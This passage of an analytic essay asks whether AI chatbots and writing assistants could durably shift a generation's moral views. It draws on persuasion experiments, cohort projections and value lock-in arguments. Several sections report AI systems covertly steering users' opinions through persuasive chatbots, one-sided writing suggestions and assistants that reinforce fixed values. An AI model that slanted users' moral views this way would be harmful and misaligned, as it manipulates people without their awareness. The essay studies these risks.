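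When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell by about half a point and stayed down. Ratings of the other four acts hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant.

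The design has a problem, however. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness when it was below. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, because a passing mood or a careless reading often contributed to the first. Their ratings would therefore have drifted in the direction the chatbot was arguing for even without the chatbot, and that drift would not fade after two weeks. The control acts are a weak check on this because their first ratings averaged 5.4, already close to the midpoint. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but the result for stricter judgements rests on only 26 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

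*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses a better design. Researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two models, each programmed with a different moral outlook. Participants answered the dilemmas alone beforehand and again two weeks afterwards. Any general drift towards moderate answers should affect both groups equally, so a difference between them is good evidence that the model's outlook matters. The paper concludes that such models reshape people's moral judgements, but with about 60 people per model, it can't estimate precisely how much.

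The table lists the experiments with a follow-up and a measured effect. The first three use a scale of 0 to 100, and the last uses a scale of 1 to 9.

| Study | Subject | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | About 10 points | 36–42% after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Presidential candidates | About 2 to 4 points | About a third after a month |
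| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Teng and colleagues, 2026 | Immorality of particular acts | 0.5 to 1.3 points | At least as much after two weeks |

### Writing assistants that lean one way

Teenagers rarely use a chatbot that has been instructed to persuade them, but many write with AI. In the Pew survey, 35 percent had used a chatbot to edit schoolwork. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest arguments for one side. The suggestions changed both what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite a later study in which biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers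 had warned them about the bias.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this can happen without anyone being persuaded by an argument. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw. A student writing about euthanasia might sincerely agree with four suggested points in favour and never think of the points against.

AI can also influence people who read what others write with it. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI help made writers seem more opinionated. Readers were more persuaded by the AI-assisted texts when this distortion was greater. So a teenager who never uses AI could still be influenced by it through classmates' essays and posts.

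Trust probably affects how much any of this matters. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. Many teenagers don't seem to suspect this. In a survey by Bickham and colleagues, at least two-thirds of teenagers called a chatbot they often used logical, accurate or warm.

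### The views models express, and why likeness matters

Since 2023, researchers who gave chatbots political questionnaires have mostly got answers somewhat to the left of the average American's. These results are weak evidence of what chatbots tell teenagers. Answers can change with the wording of the question, and a model that picks a side when limited to fixed options may present both sides when it can answer freely. Companies have also replaced most of the models used in the early tests.

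*DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss policy proposals with one of six models or to join a control group, and compared how their views changed. Such an experiment can show whether different models shift people's views in the same way, which a questionnaire can't. There is also evidence that AI makes people's work more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) concerns style rather than moral opinion, but values may well change along with style.

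How alike the models are matters because opposite influences cancel out in a cohort's average. Let *L* be the shift in support that all systems have in common, *d* the amount by which a particular system's effect differs from it, and *s* the share of young people who mainly use that system. Then

average shift = *L* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ + …

If every AI system raises its users' support for some view by 5 points, their average support rises by 5 points. If half of them use a system that raises support by 5 points and the other half use one that lowers it by 5, the average stays the same but opinions spread further apart. A chatbot that only echoed each user's existing opinions would also leave the average unchanged.

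The differences cancel out less when a few products dominate. In Common Sense Media's survey, 40 percent of children who use AI named ChatGPT as the one they used most, and 24 percent named a Google product. Suppose the systems share no lean, and each has a typical effect of 5 points in a random direction. With ten equally popular systems, the average would typically move by about 1.6 points (5 × √(10 × 0.1²)). With the survey's shares, it would move by about 2.4 points, because ChatGPT's share is so large. A lean that all the systems share would not shrink, however many systems there were.

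Someone who uses a company's models from age 13 to 23 also receives a mixture of influences if the models lean one way this year and the other way next year. A lean that survives every update can build up. Companies can change a model's influence without replacing it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which differed only in the later stages of training. The newer version moved opinion by 11.8 points and the older one by 8.6. These results show a difference in the models' persuasive power, not their opinions, and there is little good evidence on how models' moral views change between versions.

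Even a strong shared lean would not necessarily produce a cohort effect. Adults use the same models, and if the models shifted people of every age equally, the result would be a period effect. Cohorts would differ only if young people used AI more, reacted to it more strongly, or kept more of the change.

### What short experiments can't measure

None of these experiments set out to study people under 18. The largest recruited adults, and Teng and colleagues' participants were mostly university-age. Ghitza and colleagues' voting model suggests that young people differ from older people more in how long influences last than in how strongly they react at first. If that also holds for AI, an experiment on adults could roughly predict the immediate effect on a 15-year-old but badly underestimate how much of it remains at age 30.

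The amount of exposure also differs greatly. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study typically lasted 14 minutes. A teenager who uses AI for an hour a week spends the equivalent of more than 200 such conversations with it in a year, though few would be about any one moral question. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, ten conversations on the same question would shift a person's view by 19 points. Nobody knows whether they add up. Hearing the same arguments again may have little further effect, or repetition may be what makes a view last, as it seems to be for party loyalty.

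On the other hand, a model instructed to persuade is probably more forceful than one helping with homework. The experiments could therefore overstate the effect of a typical conversation while understating the effect of years of conversations.

Comparing young people who use AI a lot with those who don't would not show whether AI changes their attitudes. Common Sense Media found that 54 percent of daily AI users feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who use AI rarely or never. This could be because AI makes children lonely or because lonely children turn to AI, and the psychologist Anne Maheux told NPR that preliminary data suggest both may be happening. Comparisons of moral views would have the same problem, since a teenager who doubts her parents' beliefs may have more reason to ask a chatbot.

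### A study that could measure formative influence

A convincing study would have to begin before its members turn 18, preferably at 11 or 12, so that it could record what many of them thought before they had used AI much. It would ask them the same moral questions every year or two into their thirties, which would help to separate lasting changes from passing ones.

Researchers would also need good records of AI use, because few people can accurately recall how often they discussed fairness or sex with a chatbot three years ago. With permission from the children and their parents, researchers could collect conversation logs and note which version of the model was used. They would also have to keep those versions, or at least their answers to a standard set of questions, because companies withdraw old models and nobody could otherwise check what a participant had heard at 14.

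The hardest part of measuring AI's effect on young people's attitudes is finding differences in exposure that don't depend on what they already think. School districts that introduce an AI tutor in different years could provide them, much as China's provinces did with new textbooks. Age limits also create differences between people just under and just over 18, who are otherwise very similar, but these differences are too brief to reveal much. Someone who was 17 when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors only had to wait until their next birthday.

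A randomised trial would be stronger. Researchers can no longer realistically withhold AI from one group, because 86 percent of American children aged 9 to 17 already use some form of it, but they could assign schools to different existing assistants. This would be easier to defend than deliberately giving children an assistant with a moral bias, which would be unethical. But if all the existing assistants share a moral bias, the trial would miss its influence. To detect that, researchers would also need to compare young people who use AI different amounts.

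Such a trial would need roughly 1,570 people in each of two groups at the end to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is five percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. If half dropped out before their thirties, it would have to start with more than 3,100 in each group. Assigning whole schools instead of individual students would raise the number further, because classmates resemble one another.

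Finally, some participants should switch to a different assistant as adults, or stop using one for a while, to help show whether continued use had been keeping their views from changing.

No study of this kind appears to be under way. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey, but with new children each time. A forthcoming study by Maheux and her colleagues examines companionship and mental health among middle school students in one American state. The closest thing to a long panel is a British project, described in Ofcom's *Media habits (children)*, that follows 21 children aged 8 to 18 and has interviewed participants every year since 2014. Revealing Reality's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) reports on the project's twelfth year, when every participant had taken part before. The interviews can show how a particular child comes to rely on AI, but 21 children are far too few to measure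 its effect on a cohort's moral views. A panel that recruited 12-year-olds in 2027 would not have results from people in their thirties until 2045.

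## Could later persuasion undo a shift in an AI-shaped generation?

It will take decades to find out whether AI has changed a generation's moral views for life. The projection below is not a forecast, but it uses simple arithmetic to illustrate how long such a change would last and how much that depends on whether adults change their minds.

### A projection with sixty cohorts

Suppose a country has 60 adult cohorts of equal size. Each year one cohort enters adulthood and the oldest dies. At the start, 60 percent of every cohort supports some moral view. For the next 15 years, AI use during the formative years lowers support among new adults to 40 percent. Then the influence stops, and later cohorts again enter with 60 percent support.

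If no adult ever changes their mind, each affected cohort lowers national support by a third of a point (20 ÷ 60). After 15 years these cohorts make up a quarter of all adults, and national support has fallen to 55 percent. It stays there until about year 60, because the cohorts that die in the meantime and those that replace them both have 60 percent support. Then the affected cohorts start to die, and support returns to 60 percent by year 75.

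A 20-point effect would be very large. The classroom programme in Haryana moved opinion by the equivalent of about seven points. A shift of that size would lower national support by less than two points, though on the same timetable.

Suppose the affected cohorts start moving back in year 15. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's data, acceptance of same-sex relations rose within cohorts by about 1.3 points a year from 2002 to 2018. At that pace, a 20-point gap would close in about 15 years. But Lersch found that adults' views changed by an average of only 0.07 standard deviations a decade. On a yes-or-no question with 40 to 60 percent support, that is about 3.4 points a decade, so the same gap would take nearly 60 years to close.

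| National support | No adult change | Slow change (Lersch's average) | Fast change (1.3 points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Year 15 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Year 30 | 55% | 56.3% | 59.9% |
| Year 45 | 55% | 57.6% | 60% |
| Year 60 | 55% | 58.9% | 60% |
| Year 75 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At the fast rate, the affected cohorts return to 60 percent before any of their members turn 50. At the slow rate, the gap closes only about two years before the last of them die, so persuasion makes the episode milder but hardly any shorter.

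Even the slow rate may be too optimistic. The projection has everyone moving back towards 60 percent, but Lersch's figure, as Edelmann and colleagues describe it, is the average amount by which people changed, and some of them will have moved in opposite directions. The conversion to percentage points is also rough. If yes-or-no answers reflect an underlying attitude that follows a bell curve, closing the gap takes about 72 years, longer than the affected people's adult lives.

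The fast rate comes from an unusual period of intense public argument. Adults can also become less accepting, as they did of same-sex relations before 1991. If support in the affected cohorts fell at that earlier pace, about a quarter of a percentage point a year, starting in year 15, it would be about 28 percent by year 60, and national support would be about 52 percent.

Support also rose in every cohort after 2002, whereas in the table it changes only in the affected cohorts. If everyone's support rose by 1.3 points a year, the affected cohorts would return to 60 percent by about year 30, but the other cohorts would be near 80 percent and the country near 75. Persuasion would have more than reversed the national decline, but the affected generation would still be 20 points below the other cohorts.

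All of this assumes the influence on new adults stops after 15 years. If it continued for 30 years, national support would fall to 50 percent. After 60 years it would reach 40 percent and stay there, because turnover would be complete.

### Reasons to expect a lasting shift

#### Settled adults

On most subjects, panel studies suggest something like the slow rate. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change was somewhat more common on high-profile issues than on private attitudes, so a shift that nobody argues about could last longer than one that starts a national controversy. For example, if AI systems made a generation a little more relaxed about lying to spare people's feelings, no party or court would take up the issue, and most of those affected would have little reason to reconsider.

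The evidence that adults tend to keep their settled views is a good reason to expect an uncontested shift to last, but a much weaker reason to expect the shift to survive a serious campaign against it. People who keep their views when nobody challenges them may still change them under pressure, as older Americans did on same-sex marriage.

#### Passing views on to children

In the projection, new adults return to 60 percent as soon as the AI influence ends, but some of them will be the children of the affected generation. Suppose each generation reaches adulthood 30 years after its parents and inherits half of their gap. The cohorts entering in years 31 to 45 would then start at 50 percent instead of 60. National support would fall further, to 52.5 percent, and would still be only about 56 percent in year 75.

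The effect halves with each generation, so it eventually fades. It would be permanent only if children inherited the whole gap, and the large differences between twentieth-century cohorts show that children often disagree with their parents. If adults change their views at the fast rate, the parents would also lose most of the gap before their children were old enough to inherit it.

AI might make children more likely to inherit their parents' moral views. Parents who want to shield their children from other views now have to vet books, teachers and friends. An AI tutor and an endless supply of stories that fit the family's beliefs would make this much easier.

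#### Assistants that keep reinforcing a view

People who grew up with an AI system may go on using it as adults. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. Each user has a personal assistant that learns the user's values and then pulls the user towards what it has learned. With random variation and the influence of friends left out, the model is:

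change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

*V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's record of them, and *E* is the values that suit society at the time. α is the strength of the assistant's pull, *w* is how quickly the user learns from society, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If *E* moves at a steady speed, the user's values trail it by (α + λ) ÷ (λ*w*) time steps.

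With the paper's default settings, a user without an assistant trails by 20 steps and a user with one trails by 40. Making the assistant's pull five times stronger raises the lag to 120 steps. Making the assistant update five times faster, with the pull at its default strength, cuts the lag to 24 steps. Users may not notice the lag, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches them, and both can be out of date.

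Tomašev and colleagues chose these settings for illustration, so the settings show how reinforcement could work but not how strong it is. Their equations also imply that a personalised assistant can delay a return but not prevent it. If society's values stop changing, the assistant's record gradually comes to match the user's current values, and the assistant no longer pulls the user towards older ones.

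An assistant with fixed values of its own would be a bigger obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues also consider this case and find that values set by the developer pull users persistently towards a common centre. As an illustration, if *M* is replaced with a constant 40 percent and *E* with 60 percent, the affected cohorts settle at about 47 percent, because the assistant's pull is twice as strong as society's at the default settings. They stay there for as long as they use the assistant.

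*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how the influence might also continue in new cohorts. AI systems learn from what users say and repeat it to them, and users take the repetition for independent confirmation. In the paper's model, one AI and many users try to estimate an unknown quantity. If the users and the AI give enough weight to each other's beliefs, they all become confident of a wrong answer. With 100 users, a little more than a tenth of full weight on each side is enough. By the same mechanism, models trained on the affected generation's conversations could pass its views to the next generation.

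The users in this model never talk to one another or notice that they are hearing their own opinions. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking counteracts the loop. They also analysed real conversations with GPT models and found that, after some new versions came out, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped and stayed lower. This is some evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show whether users' views of what is right narrowed too.

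People could also stop using an AI after it had changed them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an AI that restricts what its users can do, which makes their promises to cooperate credible. People willing to cooperate with cooperators then do so, but this gives selfish people a material advantage, and selfish preferences spread. Use of the AI eventually falls to zero, and by then the population is more selfish than it was at the start. Cooperation can survive, though, if people can refuse to deal with one another.

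#### Longer lives

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says that death naturally limits how long any set of values can last. He thinks advanced AI could remove that limit, by greatly extending human life or by allowing minds to be copied into computers. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* adds that a longer-lived population would need lower birth rates to avoid overcrowding, which would slow turnover further. People who formed their moral views a century earlier would still hold power, and society might take longer to recognise its mistakes.

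The projection gives a more mixed result, because longer lives slow both the arrival of a bad shift and the recovery from it. With 80 adult cohorts instead of 60, the same 15-year influence lowers national support to 56.25 percent instead of 55, but full recovery takes until year 95. Each affected person holds the changed view for longer, but the affected cohorts make up a smaller share of the country. These two effects cancel exactly, so the yearly shortfalls add up to the same total.

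Long life also doesn't guarantee stable values. The economist Robin Hanson (2022) points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly, and that individuals change during their lives too. At the fast rate of adult change, the gap closes in 15 years whether people live to 80 or 120. Longevity matters most when adults rarely change their views, or when a few people hold power for a very long time. MacAskill's example of the second case is a Stalin who never died and could staff his government with copies of himself. A national average is a poor measure of that danger.

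### Reasons to expect recovery

#### AI influences every age at once

Adults use the same systems as teenagers. If AI lowered support by 20 points at every age, the country would fall to 40 percent, which is much worse than 55. But that drop would probably be easier to reverse. If AI could move adults by 20 points, their views could hardly be settled, so other influences should be able to move them back.

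This argument fails if the change lasts longer among the young, as it did with attitudes to the police after the killing of George Floyd. If AI's effects followed the same pattern, a shift that began among people of all ages could become generational as older people returned to their earlier views.

#### AI can also persuade people back

In the small experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot could push moral judgements in either direction. A campaign to reverse a shift could use the same tools that caused it and reach far more people than human canvassers could.

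But no participant was moved one way and then back. An experiment that did this, with some months between the two conversations, would cost little and bear directly on the question. The second move may also be harder, because if AI use in adolescence had set a person's baseline, a later conversation might shift their answer only until they drifted back to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' longest follow-up, most of the effect had disappeared within ten months. If people drifted back like this, persuasion would have to continue for years, and people who are content with their views may not want to take part.

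#### Later cohorts may differ

Young people may react against the generation before them. If support were 70 percent instead of 60 among cohorts entering after year 15, national support would return to 60 percent by year 45, even if no adult changed their mind. Without the reaction, the recovery would take thirty years longer.

A reaction could just as easily go the other way, since new cohorts have no fixed tendency to correct their elders' mistakes. MacAskill also doubts that they will stay free to correct them. He cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may similarly need newcomers who form their views without heavy pressure from those in charge. If people could design the preferences of AI systems, and eventually of their own children, they might lock in the morality of their own time. A homework chatbot is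 a far weaker tool, but whoever decides how it answers moral questions has a little of the same power.

#### Young people resist AI or use it in different ways

Most children still say they would ask a trusted adult for personal advice before a chatbot. Qiu and colleagues also found that users' messages sometimes became more diverse, perhaps because people had learned to use the models for more things. There is little direct evidence on how well adolescents resist a moral slant in a chatbot's answers.

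Resistance alone would make the shift smaller without making it end sooner. If half of each affected cohort ignored the influence completely, new adults would enter at 50 percent and national support would fall to 57.5 percent. If adults did not change their minds, support would still take until year 75 to recover. Resistance could shorten the shift only if those who resisted persuaded others their age, as friends did at Bennington.

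### Two senses of reversible

National support eventually recovers in all the projections in which the influence stops and later cohorts return to 60 percent, but the people whose views changed may not change back. A shift can end because the people who hold the new view meet arguments or evidence that change their minds, or only because they die and others take their place. Either can reverse the shift in society, but only persuasion reverses it in the people themselves.

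It can be hard to tell which kind a shift is, since people may keep a view for decades only because nobody has challenged it. Being hard to persuade is also not always bad. Most people today could not be talked into supporting slavery, and nobody thinks this is a defect in their upbringing. A sensible standard for reversibility would be that people can respond to good reasons, not that they are easy to persuade.

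The same distinction applies when AI is used to persuade people back. In Teng and colleagues' study, participants' ratings moved even though they found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. If a government reversed a generation's views this way, opinion would return to where it started, but people would not have reasoned their way there.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses criteria close to this distinction. It counts a change of position as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. It also treats correcting a factual mistake on which a moral view depended as acceptable. These tests are reasonable for an adult, who can compare the new view with an old one, but they work less well for someone who has used AI since the age of ten.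 She has no earlier values to compare hers with, so they will feel like her own whatever their source.

#### Value lock-in

The main reason to want moral change to be reversible is that people may be wrong. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warns of value lock-in, comparing present-day society to molten glass, which can still take many shapes but may one day set. He wants societies to keep their options open and, ideally, to debate what a good future would be for as long as they need before doing anything irreversible.

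His essay for Forethought uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which values are locked in once powerful actors hold a much narrower range of values than before and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. The 15-year shift in the projection doesn't meet this definition, because it is gone by year 75. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise reserves the term for features of the world that stay stable for centuries or longer.

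A temporary shift could still have permanent results if the country made a lasting decision during it. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. Values could become entrenched in the same way. If support in the projection started at 52 percent instead of 60, with the same 20-point gap, supporters would be in the minority from year 7 to year 68. If voters in those years wrote a constitution, or set the values of the AI systems that later children would use, their decision could still apply after they died.

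Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill never measures how malleable society is and treats technology as the cause of lock-in. Writing, however, greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. In Schliesser's view, a variety of values depends on institutions that sustain it and prevent empire. This correction is useful for thinking about AI, which could narrow a generation's views if one company supplied every school, or widen them if there were many suppliers with different outlooks.

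MacAskill accepts that avoiding lock-in would mean locking in some institutions, such as protections for free speech. Hanson thinks this is dangerous, because a central authority strong enough to protect open debate could also freeze values. A law requiring every children's chatbot to teach morality in an approved, open-minded way would carry a small version of this risk. It would give all the systems the same bias, which differences between suppliers could no longer cancel out.

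Demanding that a shift be reversible isn't neutral either. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) argues that it isn't enough to promote open-minded values while paying little attention to people who seriously disagree about ends. Devout parents who hope that nobody will ever argue their daughter out of her faith would see a demand that she remain persuadable as taking a side.

In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept that values could lock in, but doubt that concern for the distant future will be one of those values while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. This suggests that some values last more easily than others. A shift towards caring more about strangers might need constant support that a shift back towards one's own family would not.

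#### Parents and schools

Parents deliberately give their children moral views that will last a lifetime, and most people think they should. So an AI-shaped generation would not have been wronged merely because it kept some of its views for life.

There are still good reasons to judge AI's influence differently from that of parents. Parents disagree with one another, so their mistakes partly cancel out across a cohort, and their children meet classmates from other homes. Children also know their parents as people with opinions, and can question them and eventually rebel. A widely used AI system could give millions of children the same slant without any of them recognising it as one. The closest comparison is a national curriculum with a single approved morality, which many people would oppose even though they are happy for parents to teach their children right and wrong.

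A shift that ends only when the people who hold the new view die still meets a weak requirement of reversibility, as long as later cohorts are free to form different views. Society can change its mind this way, but only slowly, and turnover can remove good views as well as bad ones. The shift fails a stronger requirement if the influence that produced the view also made people less able to consider reasons against it. Parents and schools can fail this requirement too. A school fails it by teaching pupils one answer and punishing questions, but not by teaching the same answer along with the best objections to it, even if most of its pupils never change their minds.
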